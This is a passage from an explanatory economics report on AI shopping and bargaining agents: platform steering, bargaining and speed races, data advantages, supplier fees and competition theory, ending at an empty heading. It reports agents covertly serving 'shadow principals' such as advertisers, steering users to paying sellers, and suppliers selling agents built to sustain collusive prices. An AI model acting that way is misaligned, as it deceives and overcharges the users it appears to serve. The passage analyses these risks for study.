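Steering can also happen without anyone planning it. AI shopping agents often favour products near the top of a list. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a platform that sells the top places to the highest bidders profits from this bias even if it does not know about it. Sellers learn by trial and error which descriptions and reference prices make agents choose their products, and they need no agreement with the platform to do so. Copies of one model also share the bias, so their mistakes add up.

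How a shopping assistant earns money can affect how many questions it asks. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites a theoretical model in which a platform that wants completed sales may ask shoppers little about what they like. A platform that earns commission may ask more, because the answers let sellers charge higher prices. One likely reason is that a camper who is shown exactly the right tent is less likely to choose another that costs $10 less.

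Some evidence suggests that steering works on people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. Many more people selected randomly chosen e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had ordinary placement in search results. But when participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1, the groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Sellers would therefore have reason to pay for this kind of promotion, but harm to buyers remains unproved, at least for something as cheap as an e-book.

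### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that steering will be normal unless someone intervenes. They distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one party, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who move between the parties and may have interests of their own. Today's large platforms are go-betweens that take value from both sides and set the terms on which they can meet. A "platform agent" is an AI agent that a current or aspiring large platform company controls and designs to serve its own interests.

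They give several reasons to expect platform agents to come first. Existing platforms already have users and records of how those users work, which they can use to build good agents. These platforms have also invested billions in AI and need a return. AI companies that want to replace them have a reason to copy their business model. Platform agents could then favour products from their owner, its advertisers or firms that share revenue with it. Someone who lets an agent do all their shopping gets less practice at checking prices independently, and switching costs rise as the agent learns that person's habits.

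Kapoor and colleagues prefer "agent advocates", which act only for their users and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. A buyer and a seller with such agents would still need a service to find each other, but their agents could watch that service for abuse and move to a better one. Kapoor and colleagues think agent advocates would require capable models that the platforms do not own, affordable computing power, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

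They also raise objections to their proposal. Many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, just as hundreds of millions use the big companies' chatbots although alternatives exist. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. A company that sells agent advocates may later find it more profitable to charge others for steering its users, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. They reply that agents are a better tool for decentralisation than earlier ones, because a small company with a good model can build an agent that works across several platforms without asking everyone to move at once.

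Agents that deal directly with one another would also need protection against fraud, so Kapoor and colleagues propose clearinghouses that check transactions. They doubt that clearinghouses would become the new platforms, because each would do only one job, while a platform bundles many. The Shapley example is a reason to be less confident, because a service that does one job can still claim a full share if every transaction needs it. Agent advocates would therefore want at least two clearinghouses to choose from.

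One reply to these fears is that users will leave an agent that serves them badly. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) adds that a general assistant comparing several brands may have no reason to favour any one merchant's revenue. It recommends that merchants who want a salesperson run a separate agent that openly acts for them. The claim about neutrality seems right for an assistant funded by subscriptions, but it is weaker once sellers pay the assistant's maker different amounts.

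Users will also leave only if they notice that something is wrong. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve while it appears to work for the user. These parties can influence a model's training data or the information it receives later, and the user may not notice. As people stop visiting websites themselves, advertisers may move their budgets to the makers of agents, which would create more shadow principals. Stocker and Lehr also point out that users who have had good service for years are more exposed if the agent later changes, because they trust it and no longer check its work.

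The losses could be hard to see even when they are large in total. A household that spends $20,000 a year through its assistant and overpays by 1 percent loses $200, and no single purchase looks suspicious. Fifty million such households together lose $10 billion a year. Users could detect the overpayment by giving the same task to two assistants, but few will do so for routine purchases. A consumer organisation could run the test for them, though the offers its test accounts receive might not match those a family gets from its own personalised agent.

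### Bargaining with a stronger agent

A seller would accept as little as $60 for a chair and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between benefits both, and they bargain over how to split the $40 of value the sale creates. A price of $80 gives each side $20. If the seller's agent is better at bargaining and gets $90, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10.

Which side does better depends partly on patience. In a well-known model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns to make offers, and every rejected offer makes the eventual deal worth less to both. If d₁ and d₂ are the fractions of the deal's value that the first and the second party keep after one round of delay, the party that makes the first offer gets a share of

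(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

If each party loses 10 percent of the value per round, d₁ and d₂ are both 0.9 and the first party gets 53 percent, or about $21 of the $40. If the first party loses only 1 percent per round and the second still loses 10 percent, the first party's share rises to 92 percent, or almost $37.

This gives people a reason to delegate. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that it can help to have someone with different incentives bargain for you, and note that the best delegate is often less desperate to agree. Employees with exactly the right amount of stubbornness are hard to find, but an owner can in principle set an agent's goals much more precisely. The tactic works only if the other side believes the owner won't step in and accept a worse offer. An owner with a million agents may be more believable than a person selling one chair, because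 it loses little from a single failed sale and a reputation for firmness helps it in all the others.

If both sides do this, they can destroy the value they are bargaining over. Suppose each owner programs its agent to be either flexible or tough, without knowing the other's choice. A tough agent insists on $30 of the $40. Two flexible agents split the value equally, a tough agent gets $30 from a flexible one, and two tough agents never agree. Neither choice is always better. In the symmetric equilibrium, each owner picks the tough agent half the time, so a quarter of deals fail and the two sides together receive $30 on average instead of $40. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" of this kind.

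The owner of a better bargaining agent can use it in its own trades or rent it to others. Suppose a buyer and a seller with ordinary agents trade a chair for $80, and each gains $20. A better agent rents for $4 per deal and moves $10 of the gain to its user if the other side has an ordinary agent. If one party rents it, that party gains $26 after the fee and the other gains only $10. The other party then rents it too, because doing so raises its gain to $16. The price returns to $80, and each party is $4 worse off than at the start. The supplier earns $8 on every sale without making the chair cheaper or better. Stocker and Lehr describe a similar arms race, and they expect it to favour whoever has more money, data and computing power.

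This margin can last only as long as the supplier's agent stays better than the next best one. There must also be room to bargain. If many sellers offered the same chair, competition would push the price down to about $60, however clever their agents were. But Stocker and Lehr think agents could turn many purchases into a "market of one", with a price negotiated for each customer, and bargaining skill would then matter in far more trades.

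*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points to procurement, where companies could use agents to bargain with the many suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator's time. The paper compares an agent's deals with what bargaining theory predicts for perfectly rational parties, to show whether the agent creates value, moves it from one side to the other, or wastes it by delaying or accepting bad deals. An owner whose agents create value can charge for them and still leave both sides better off. Tests have found gaps between models, and *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) observes that even small gaps could add up to a systematic disadvantage for users of weaker agents.

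The other side can also respond by changing what it sells. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and six rental firms. The firms advertised a daily rate of about $70, below their $80 cost, and made up the difference with a refuelling charge and an optional extra that customers had to cancel online before a deadline. Customers cancelled in time on 36 percent of rentals when unaided and on 97 percent when an assistant could cancel for them.

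Half the customers received assistants, which saved them $13.70 each per day as long as the rental firms could not react. Once the firms could change their prices, they raised the daily rate and cut fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $5 of that came from lower bills, and the other $3.70 came from helping customers who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for taxis. Customers without assistants paid about the same as before. The owner of an assistant could therefore charge less than the early savings suggested, and Huang and Xiao expect the value of avoiding fees to disappear as firms stop charging them. They also found that rental firms could respond by accepting cancellations only by phone, which cut the assisted success rate to at most 13 percent.

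These customers were simulated and read the small print hundreds of times more often than real people do, so the dollar amounts are weak evidence about actual car rental.

### Speed

A wholesaler lists a pallet of coffee at $900 just as the market price rises to $1,000. The first agent to notice can buy the pallet and resell it for a profit of $100, and the second gets nothing. That profit comes from the wholesaler, which was slow to raise its price. In other cases it comes from slower buyers, for example when one fleet buys all the cheap hotel rooms for a festival and resells them at a higher price.

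Since the fastest agent takes everything, a lead of a few milliseconds can be worth as much as a lead of an hour, which gives rivals a strong reason to overtake the leader. Two equally fast owners would each win half of the $100 prizes, so either would gain by spending another $20 per prize on faster equipment to win nearly all of them. The other would then have to match that spending. If this continues, most of the $100 goes to whoever sells fast servers and connections, and the wholesaler is no better off. The margin lasts only for an owner with a source of speed that others cannot buy, such as a marketplace operator that lets its own agents see new offers first.

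Speed may also win sales because of a fault in the buyers' agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites an experiment in which shopping agents favored the first proposal they received so strongly that responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A seller with a fast agent could then charge more for a worse product. Better training could remove this bias and the margin that depends on it.

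Market rules can remove the advantage of speed. A batch auction, for example, treats all orders that arrive within a set interval, such as one second, as simultaneous. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that current protocols let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but none settles who gets the resource when many agents want it. Without such a rule, the default is likely to be first come, first served. A company that supplies the missing rule could itself gain a gateway position, and might then sell priority.

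### Learning from other people's transactions

An agent has to know something about its user to be useful, and what it says can reveal what it knows. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) treats a buyer's agent as a new source of data for the seller, because what the agent says depends on how the user was described to it. An agent working for someone who will pay $200 for headphones may ask different questions from one working for a student, even if neither mentions a budget.

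A small example shows what such hints are worth. Suppose headphones cost a shop $80, and half of its buyers would pay up to $200 while the other half would pay up to $150. If the shop cannot tell them apart, its best price is $150. Everyone buys, and the shop makes $70 per buyer. At $200 only half would buy, and its average profit would fall to $60. Now suppose the agents' questions let the shop correctly guess a buyer's limit 80 percent of the time. It charges $200 to buyers it thinks will pay that much and $150 to the rest, and its average profit rises to $83. Most of the big spenders pay $50 more than before, and one buyer in ten leaves without headphones because the shop wrongly asked for $200.

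The owner of a large fleet or marketplace can collect such hints from the customers of many shops. The offers people reject show their limits most clearly. The owner could use this knowledge in its own trades, sell it to merchants, or use it to train better bargaining agents. The Open Markets Institute warns that an agent may know more than the seller does about what a person would pay.

The advantage lasts only while the information stays exclusive and current. Information about what a family would have paid for a flight last August soon goes out of date, but the fact that the family never compares prices stays useful for years. Privacy law or a contract can also end the advantage. Users can tell their agent less, but it will then serve them less well. *Paying to Know* proposes a market in which information flows the other way, with buyers' agents paying sellers a fraction of a cent for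 verified facts about a product.

### Supplying agents to both sides

When one company supplies the agents for both the buyer and the seller, it can collect two fees on a sale, as the supplier of the better bargaining agent did. It could also learn both parties' limits. If it knows that the seller of the chair would take $60 and the buyer would pay $100, it can charge almost $40 in total fees without losing the sale. It could charge that much only if the two sides had no other way to trade.

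Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of collusion between competing sellers who buy agents from the same company. The value of an agent to one firm can depend on which agents other firms use, so a supplier might "backdoor collusion" by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high when they compete with each other. The sellers would never have to talk, because each would choose the agent that made it the most money.

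Suppose two shops share 100 customers a day for a product that costs them $6. At a price of $9, each shop earns 50 × $3 = $150 a day. If one shop cuts its price to $8.90, it gets all the customers and earns $290 a day until the other responds. A price war then brings both prices down to $6.50 and each shop's earnings down to $25 a day. If the rival is a human who needs a day to react, the price cutter gains $140 once and then earns $125 a day less than before. An agent that reacts within a minute reduces the one-off gain to about ten cents. Price cuts are then no longer worthwhile, customers keep paying $9, and each shop would pay the supplier up to $125 a day for an agent that protects the high price.

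In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high by themselves, so a supplier would not need to intend this result. But the arrangement is fragile. It works best when there are few sellers and nearly all use agents that react in the same way. A third shop with an independent agent and enough stock could charge $8 and take many of the customers.

Buyers' agents can also push prices down. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI that advises consumers biases its recommendations to make a monopolist charge less. For instance, an agent might refuse to recommend anything above $8, even to people who would pay $9. A company that supplied agents to both buyers and shops would have to decide whether to sell buyers an agent that undermined the one it sold to shops. If shops paid more, buyers might get a weaker agent without knowing it.

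### A model supplier that charges everyone

The owner of an AI model can earn money from agents it doesn't run. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of output and a fixed access fee that each firm pays once. In one sector, many firms with slightly different products decide whether to replace some of their workers with AI. Displaced workers look for jobs in the other sector, where the extra competition for work lowers their wages.

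The usage fee raises prices directly. In the model, firms add a fixed percentage to their costs, so if the markup is 25 percent, a $1 usage fee raises the price by $1.25.

The access fee works by reducing the number of firms. Suppose consumers spend $1 billion a year on the sector's products. If firms charge 25 percent more than their running costs, a fifth of their revenue, or $200 million, is left after those costs. If each firm also has to buy a government licence for $1 million, there is room for 200 firms. Adding an access fee of $1 million doubles each firm's fixed cost and leaves room for only 100. The supplier collects $100 million, and consumers have half as many products to choose from. Under the model's formula for the value of variety, with national income held constant, this is as bad for consumers as a 19 percent price rise.

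The supplier cannot charge whatever it likes, because a firm can always go back to making its product without AI. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier. For the markup used here, the highest usage fee is

highest usage fee = C × (F / (F + A))^(1/4) − W

where C is the cost of making one unit without AI, W is the labour that a unit still needs with AI, F is the licence fee and A is the access fee. Take C as $10, W as $2 and F as $1 million, and ignore any effect of the fees on wages. With no access fee, the supplier can charge $8 per unit. With an access fee of $1 million, it can charge at most $6.41.

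If a regulator caps the usage fee at $5, firms will accept an access fee of up to about $3.2 million, so the supplier can use the access fee to recover much of the income it lost to the cap. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator who wants to limit the supplier's income has to control both fees.

Wages also affect the limit. When most firms adopt AI, displaced workers become cheaper to hire, which lowers C, the cost of producing without AI. If C falls from $10 to $9, the highest usage fee without an access fee falls from $8 to $7. The supplier's margin therefore depends partly on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere.

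These workers can lose twice, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". They lose first when AI becomes cheap enough to replace them. If the price of AI later rises moderately, products become more expensive but no jobs come back, because in this model a firm either uses AI or doesn't. The fees also leave the country, which reduces what everyone has to spend.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The economic model has one AI supplier, and none of its profits return to the people who pay the fees. If domestic shareholders received the profits and spent them at home, or if the government taxed them, the country would lose less. Athey and Scott Morton also acknowledge that strict limits on fees could discourage investment in better AI models, and that open models, new entrants or fast imitators might keep the supplier's prices down. A firm that can switch to an equally good AI model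 will not accept a usage fee of $8 when another supplier charges $1, even if going back to human workers would cost more.

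## Theory: why competition might remove the margin

An owner who bargains well, runs a busy gateway or rents out a good model can still earn very little if customers have alternatives. Competition economics gives several reasons why they might. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and the market for AI agents meets some of these conditions better than others.

### Price competition between similar suppliers

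In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that two sellers can be enough to remove a monopoly's profit. Suppose two firms offer identical purchasing agents, a task costs either of them 20 cents to run, and both charge 90 cents. If one firm cuts its price to 89 cents, it wins all the customers, so the other does better by charging 88 cents. The cuts stop only at 20 cents, where neither firm can gain by going lower, and adding more firms would not change that price.

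AI agents seem to fit Bertrand's argument well. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider what happens if agents greatly reduce the costs of finding prices, negotiating and enforcing contracts, which are central to Coase's theory of the firm. They expect AI agents to have less pricing power than human agents, who often charge a percentage of the deal. The best human negotiators are expensive because they are scarce and work hardest for a large reward, whereas an owner of software can copy it at almost no cost, and the copies need no bonus. One of the paper's five authors works for Amazon, though the paper states that its views are not the company's.

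The history of the internet is a reason for caution. Many economists expected online shopping to produce Bertrand competition, as Shahidi and colleagues recall, but shops went on charging different prices. One possible explanation is that people's time became more valuable, so comparing shops still didn't seem worth the time. Agents would remove that obstacle. Another possible explanation is that products differ, in which case easier search can even raise prices. Agents could strengthen this effect by getting better at finding the product that suits each user.

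Bertrand's argument also requires each firm to be able to serve every customer. Suppose there are 100 customers and each firm has enough computing power for only 60. If one firm charges its running cost of 20 cents, the other can charge 90 cents to the 40 customers its rival cannot serve and earn 40 × $0.70 = $28, whereas selling at cost would earn it nothing. Prices therefore stay above running costs while computing power is scarce, although chip makers and data centres may collect much of the difference. Shahidi and colleagues add that if an agent performs better with more computation, its price could rise with the stakes of the deal, though they expect the benefit of extra computation to diminish eventually.

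High fixed costs create another difficulty. If a supplier spends $1 billion a year on training and handles 100 billion tasks at a running cost of 1 cent each, it has to charge 2 cents per task to break even. If a price war cuts the price to 1 cent, every such supplier loses $1 billion a year until some leave and the survivors charge more. Competition may therefore remove the profit but leave a margin over running costs.

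A fierce price war can also drive out so many sellers that the survivors can charge 4 cents. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian reviewed economies of scale, switching costs and network effects in technology industries and judged that most of them push towards higher concentration. AI sellers may not start a price war at all. In the simulated markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), pricing agents running on Gemini or Claude started above the monopoly price, but then lowered their prices.

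### The highest fee an incumbent can charge

Real suppliers differ in quality, and leaving one of them takes effort. Suppose a rival could serve the user of an established assistant for $0.20 per transaction. The user would spend $12 worth of time on moving to the rival and expects to make 50 transactions there, so the switching cost is $0.24 per transaction. The established assistant is also better, and the user values the difference at $0.50 per transaction. If the rival cuts its fee to its cost, the user will stay as long as the incumbent charges no more than

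highest fee = rival's cost + switching cost per transaction + value of the quality lead

= $0.20 + $0.24 + $0.50 = $0.94

If a transaction costs the incumbent $0.20 too, its margin can be as high as $0.74. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Situation | Rival's cost | Switching cost | Quality lead | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.20 | $0.24 | $0.50 | $0.94 |
| An agent handles the move, leaving the user 50 cents' worth of effort | $0.20 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.71 |
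| The rival also matches the incumbent's quality | $0.20 | $0.01 | $0.00 | $0.21 |
| The incumbent has years of user history, which would take $60 worth of effort to rebuild | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.50 | $1.90 |

Easy switching alone still leaves the incumbent a margin of 51 cents, because most of its original margin came from having higher quality than its rival. The incumbent loses nearly all of its margin only when the rival also catches up in quality.

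An agent can remove some switching costs more easily than others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes work that software can do, such as converting data and testing connections, from coordination among people. A company whose suppliers and customers all use one system gains little by switching on its own. According to the paper, platforms will probably resist with usage limits and contract terms but struggle to enforce them, because an agent can scroll, click and pause as a person does.

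The switching cost created by user history may be the hardest to remove. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that someone who has confided in an assistant for years will find it psychologically as well as practically hard to leave. It argues that this effect should weaken if users have strong rights to take their data with them and common standards let a new assistant read it. With both, the $60 in the table might fall to a dollar or two.

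The formula assumes that users compare assistants. Suppose 60 of every 100 users never look beyond the default on their phone and would pay up to $2 per transaction before giving up on assistants. At 94 cents, the incumbent keeps all 100 users and earns $74 if each makes one purchase. At $2, it keeps only the 60 but earns 60 × $1.80 = $108. The incumbent would therefore make more by charging $2 and losing the other 40, and only those 40 would benefit from a rival's lower price.

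A high fee need not make the owner rich, because the firm may have paid heavily to win the customer. Tuck School of Business' *lock in* describes a telephone customer who would lose $100 by changing carriers. The carrier can overcharge that customer by about $99 in total over the years. Rivals can foresee this, so each might offer almost $99 to sign the customer up. According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, such competition through introductory offers and price wars can adequately replace ordinary competition and may even be fiercer.

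But firms bid only for customers who are still free to choose. A company that already has 100 million users doesn't have to pay to attract them again, and one whose assistant comes installed on the phone may never have to bid. Newcomers also need the money up front. Paying $99 to each of 50 million users would cost them about $5 billion before they collected any fees.

### Open-weight models as a ceiling on price

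Bertrand's argument applies to companies that host the same open-weight model, so the price of using it should fall close to the cost of hosting. The owner of a closed model can charge that price plus what its quality lead is worth to customers and what switching would cost them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that closed suppliers cut prices in response to major open releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace in which the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and capabilities, as expected if customers see them as substitutes.

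The ceiling can be high. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. A customer who knows this and still pays $10 must think that the better model and avoiding the trouble of switching are together worth more than $9.50 an hour. Paying the extra is reasonable for a programmer paid $80 an hour if the better model saves ten minutes, but not for a simple task such as having an agent reorder printer paper.

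*State of AI* (2026) found a similar division in usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Usage responded weakly to price. Closed models kept much of the high-value work, while open models handled large volumes of cheaper tasks. Owners of the best models could therefore keep a good margin on the tasks where mistakes are expensive, even if the price of routine shopping and scheduling fell to cost.

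Suppliers can also use openness to keep customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an incumbent that sets its price and degree of openness together when an alternative is available. As a customer gains experience with the incumbent's model, the incumbent may first benefit from restricting openness and later from cutting its fee and opening up. Open models limit prices only as long as someone keeps paying to train ones that are nearly as good as the best closed models.

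Cheaper models do little to reduce the margins of companies that sell something other than models. Suppose an open-weight model cuts the cost of a transaction from 20 cents to 10 for both the incumbent assistant and its rival. The highest fee the incumbent can charge falls from 94 to 84 cents, but its cost falls by the same amount, so its margin is still 74 cents. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* likewise concludes that competitive pressure falls mainly on the model layer. A firm may still protect its profits through distribution, proprietary data or customer relationships, though according to the paper these advantages may not last either.

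### The threat of entry

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that even a market with one seller can have low prices if it is "contestable", meaning that a newcomer can enter, undercut the incumbent and leave without losing money. An airline with a monopoly on a route might keep fares low because another airline could move a plane there next week, and move it away if fares fell. The newcomer needs access to the same technology and customers as the incumbent, a way to recover its entry costs, and time to make a profit before the incumbent cuts prices.

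Running a fleet of AI agents comes fairly close to this ideal. A newcomer can rent a model by the token and servers by the hour, and stop paying for both if the business fails. Training a model is not close to the ideal, because a developer can't resell a failed training run the way an airline can resell a plane. The threat of entry should therefore restrain fleet owners more than model owners.

Fast pricing software weakens the threat of entry. Suppose a marketplace handles 100,000 transactions a day and charges $1 for each, at a cost of 20 cents. A newcomer would have to spend $1 million to enter, which it couldn't get back if it left. At a price of 90 cents it would earn 70 cents per transaction, so it would need all the market's transactions for about two weeks to break even. But the incumbent's software can match the new price within a minute. The newcomer foresees this and stays out,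 so the incumbent keeps charging $1. Large buyers could solve the problem by signing contracts with the newcomer before it enters. Households would find that harder to organise.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued in early 2026 that new entrants are already disciplining the market, in comments to the Autorité de la concurrence, which was then studying conversational agents. ICLE's *About Us* page describes it as a nonprofit, privately funded research centre whose supporters include "industry partners". Truth on the Market, a blog its scholars write for, discloses that companies including Amazon, Facebook and Google have given ICLE general financial support. InfluenceWatch, citing tax filings, lists $100,000 in 2022 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and $592,000 in 2021 from the Charles Koch Institute. ICLE advises authorities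 not to presume that building AI into existing services harms competition, and some of its funders would benefit if authorities followed that advice.

ICLE argues that many of the barriers economists predicted have turned out to be low. Like Korinek and Vipra, it considers network effects weaker than on earlier platforms. Private data matters less as public datasets grow and developers train on synthetic data. Investors keep funding new firms, and services increasingly specialise in different uses. By ICLE's figures, ChatGPT's share of global chatbot traffic fell from about 86 percent between April 2024 and March 2025 to about 65 percent in January 2026. Meta had less than 1 percent, even though it offered its assistant to WhatsApp's enormous user base. ICLE infers that the threat of displacement may matter as much as market share.

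The Meta example is good evidence that a prominent position alone cannot sell a product people don't want. ChatGPT's decline is harder to interpret. A firm with a 65 percent share contributes 65² = 4,225 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, more than the total for a market of four equal firms. ICLE attributes the decline partly to Gemini. That competition is real, but it comes from an incumbent platform, Google, which can promote Gemini through its phone operating system, browser and search engine.

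Investment also supports both sides. ICLE cites a report that Anthropic was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. That money pays for a strong competitor, but investors who accept such a valuation must expect large profits that competition won't remove. Network effects may be weak for a chatbot but strong for a marketplace of agents, where merchants and buyers attract each other.

### Temporary profit as a reward

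ICLE prefers to judge competition by investment, innovation and small firms' ability to raise money, and gives less weight to current market shares and margins. Joseph Schumpeter made the classic case for this view in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that the most important competition comes from new products and methods, which can destroy an established firm, and that large temporary profits persuade people to attempt them.

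Suppose a company can develop a much better agent for $6 billion and earn $2.5 billion a year above running costs until rivals catch up. If rivals need three years, the company collects $7.5 billion and the project is worthwhile. If they can copy the agent after one year, it collects only $2.5 billion, and a company that foresees this will not start. A rule that capped its earnings at $1 billion a year would have the same effect. In Schumpeter's view, a high margin today may simply be the return on an earlier risky investment.

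His argument depends on another company eventually replacing the leader. A leader can prevent this by buying promising challengers or by signing exclusive contracts while it is ahead. Korinek and Vipra think it could also do so by using its best model to build the next one. Replacement also does more to limit lasting power than to lower prices. If the leading company changes every three years and each one charges a 50 percent margin, users always pay the margin, but no single owner collects it for long.

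### Using several assistants at once

Multi-homing protects sellers as well as users. Suppose a shop earns $10 on each sale, and 100 of its buyers reach it through one assistant. If these buyers use no other assistant, the shop would lose $1,000 by leaving, so the assistant's owner can charge up to $10 per sale. If 80 of them also use a second assistant that charges sellers nothing, the shop can still reach those 80 after it leaves and would lose only 20 sales, or $200. The first assistant's owner can then charge no more than $2 on each of the 100 sales.

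*Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that agents can make multi-homing almost effortless. A household's agent could search several marketplaces for the same tent and order from the cheapest, so the marketplaces would have to compete for each order. But the household would rely on a single agent to search, and sellers could not avoid it. The agent's maker might end up with the margin the marketplaces lost.

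People may also choose not to spread their business across several assistants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) examines whether people stay with one assistant because it is better or because they are stuck. The paper counts the tasks people send to more than one assistant, since trying a second one once proves little. Users have a sensible reason to stay with one, because an assistant that sees all of someone's purchases and messages will know that person better than one that sees half.

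### Cheaper search, and who may talk to whom

Existing marketplaces earn part of their fees by making it easy for buyers and sellers to deal with each other. Amazon, for instance, requires sellers to describe products in a set format and buyers to use its search page. Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research observe that this service loses value once a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can work out the details in ordinary language. Buyers could then find hotels, restaurants and music without a platform. Platforms would keep the jobs that conversation between agents does not replace, such as settling disputes and selling trip insurance, but low switching costs could force them to compete hard for that work.

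Rothschild and colleagues distinguish between what agents can technically discuss and whom they are allowed to contact. Better technology settles the first, but companies and governments decide the second, and they could take one of two directions. In an "agentic walled garden", a large firm gives away an assistant but limits which agents it can deal with, much as app stores limit what runs on a phone. Meta did something like this in March 2025, when it launched free service agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram that only users of its platforms could reach. In an open "web of agents", people and businesses control their own agents, and any agent can trade with any other, as any browser can open any website.

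A walled garden can screen out fraudulent agents and insure users against mistakes, but its owner can take large profits and keep out competitors. An open web needs many companies and governments to agree on standards, and it needs reliable ways to find agents and decide which to trust. Even on an open web, a firm that dominated the search for agents could sell higher rankings, so openness would not guarantee low fees. Rothschild and colleagues compare the present with the late 1990s, when the web was spreading online business among many sites and it was far from obvious which platforms would come to dominate.

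A single shopper faces a choice like the one Kapoor and colleagues describe between platform agents and agent advocates. Shahidi and colleagues call a user's own agent "bring-your-own" and a platform's agent "bowling-shoe", after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. The platform's agent needs no setup and has access to data that outsiders lack, while the user's agent can compare platforms. In an interview for LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi said that firms and regulators are now deciding which kind people will use, and that their decisions will be "hard to reverse once defaults are set".

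If agents do get access, their effect on prices could be large. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that even a small search cost can destroy price competition. Suppose many shops sell the same kettle for $30, and visiting another shop takes $2 worth of a shopper's time. Any one shop can charge $31, because nobody already there will leave to save a dollar. Every shop can do the same, so the price climbs until it reaches the level a monopolist would choose. An agent that checks every shop at once for a fraction of a cent removes the search cost that lets shops raise their prices this way.

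But agents also make search more informative, which can have the opposite effect. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model buyers who inspect sellers one at a time and benefit from what earlier buyers learned. When sellers are alike and set their own prices, easier search never leaves consumers worse off in the equilibrium they study, but more informative search sometimes does, because it weakens competition. For example, a host who thinks either of two caterers would do can pick the cheaper one. If an agent discovers that only one of them can cook for a guest with an allergy, the guest is safer, but that caterer no longer has to compete with the other on price.

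*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* describes another way helpful agents can raise prices. In its model, three firms sell a high-, a middle- and a low-quality product, and an assistant shows each shopper the two that suit them best. Some shoppers see the middle product beside the expensive one and others see it beside the cheap one, but its firm can charge only one price. Suppose 60 shoppers would pay $50 for it and 40 would pay $25, and ignore production costs. The firm earns 60 × $50 = $3,000 at the high price and 100 × $25 = $2,500 at the low one, so it keeps the high price and gives up the 40 poorer shoppers. Its rivals then face less pressure to cut their own prices. Prices can rise even when the agent chooses for the shopper, because it gives full weight to differences in quality that people tend to underrate.

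Search costs may also return as fees. Agents can flood websites with requests, and Shahidi and colleagues note that Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, has introduced a way for site owners to charge agents for each visit. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) considers a platform that sells tokens to merchants, who pass them to shoppers' agents to cover the cost of examining their products. When the token price rises, agents search less, and both shoppers and merchants lose. A platform could thus earn money from search costs that agents seemed likely to remove.

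### Buyers' agents that bargain back

A seller's advantage in bargaining often comes from the buyer's hurry. In Rubinstein's model, a patient seller who moved first could leave an impatient buyer with only about $3 of the $40 gain. If an agent makes the buyer as patient as the seller, the buyer's share rises to nearly $20. Shahidi and colleagues explain that an agent could do this because it is limited more by computation than by time, so it can start early and bargain with many sellers at once. An agent could begin to negotiate a summer rental a year and a half ahead, when its user is under no pressure to accept an offer.

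Agents could also stop firms from profiting from customers' mistakes. Many people choose phone contracts that don't fit the way they use their phones, and an agent that knew their habits could pick a cheaper one. Hadfield and Koh also cite work by Dai and Koh (2024) in which the gap between what people want and what is chosen for them can lower market prices for everyone. An agent that gives more weight to price than its user does might have this effect, because sellers would have to charge less to win its business.

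Sellers will adapt. Shahidi and colleagues expect some to make prices harder to compare, and in Huang and Xiao's simulation the rental firms raised their daily rates once assistants helped customers avoid fees. If every household's agent bargained with 200 landlords, each landlord would receive hundreds of enquiries from people who are unlikely to rent, and might charge for enquiries or ignore them.

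Patience is of little use against a gateway the buyer cannot avoid. A family cannot credibly threaten to leave the only payment system its shops accept, but a company whose assistant serves 50 million families could, because the payment system would lose all of them at once. The owner of a very large fleet may therefore be the most effective check on a powerful gateway, but families will see the savings only if that owner has to compete for their business.

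### Two margins in a row

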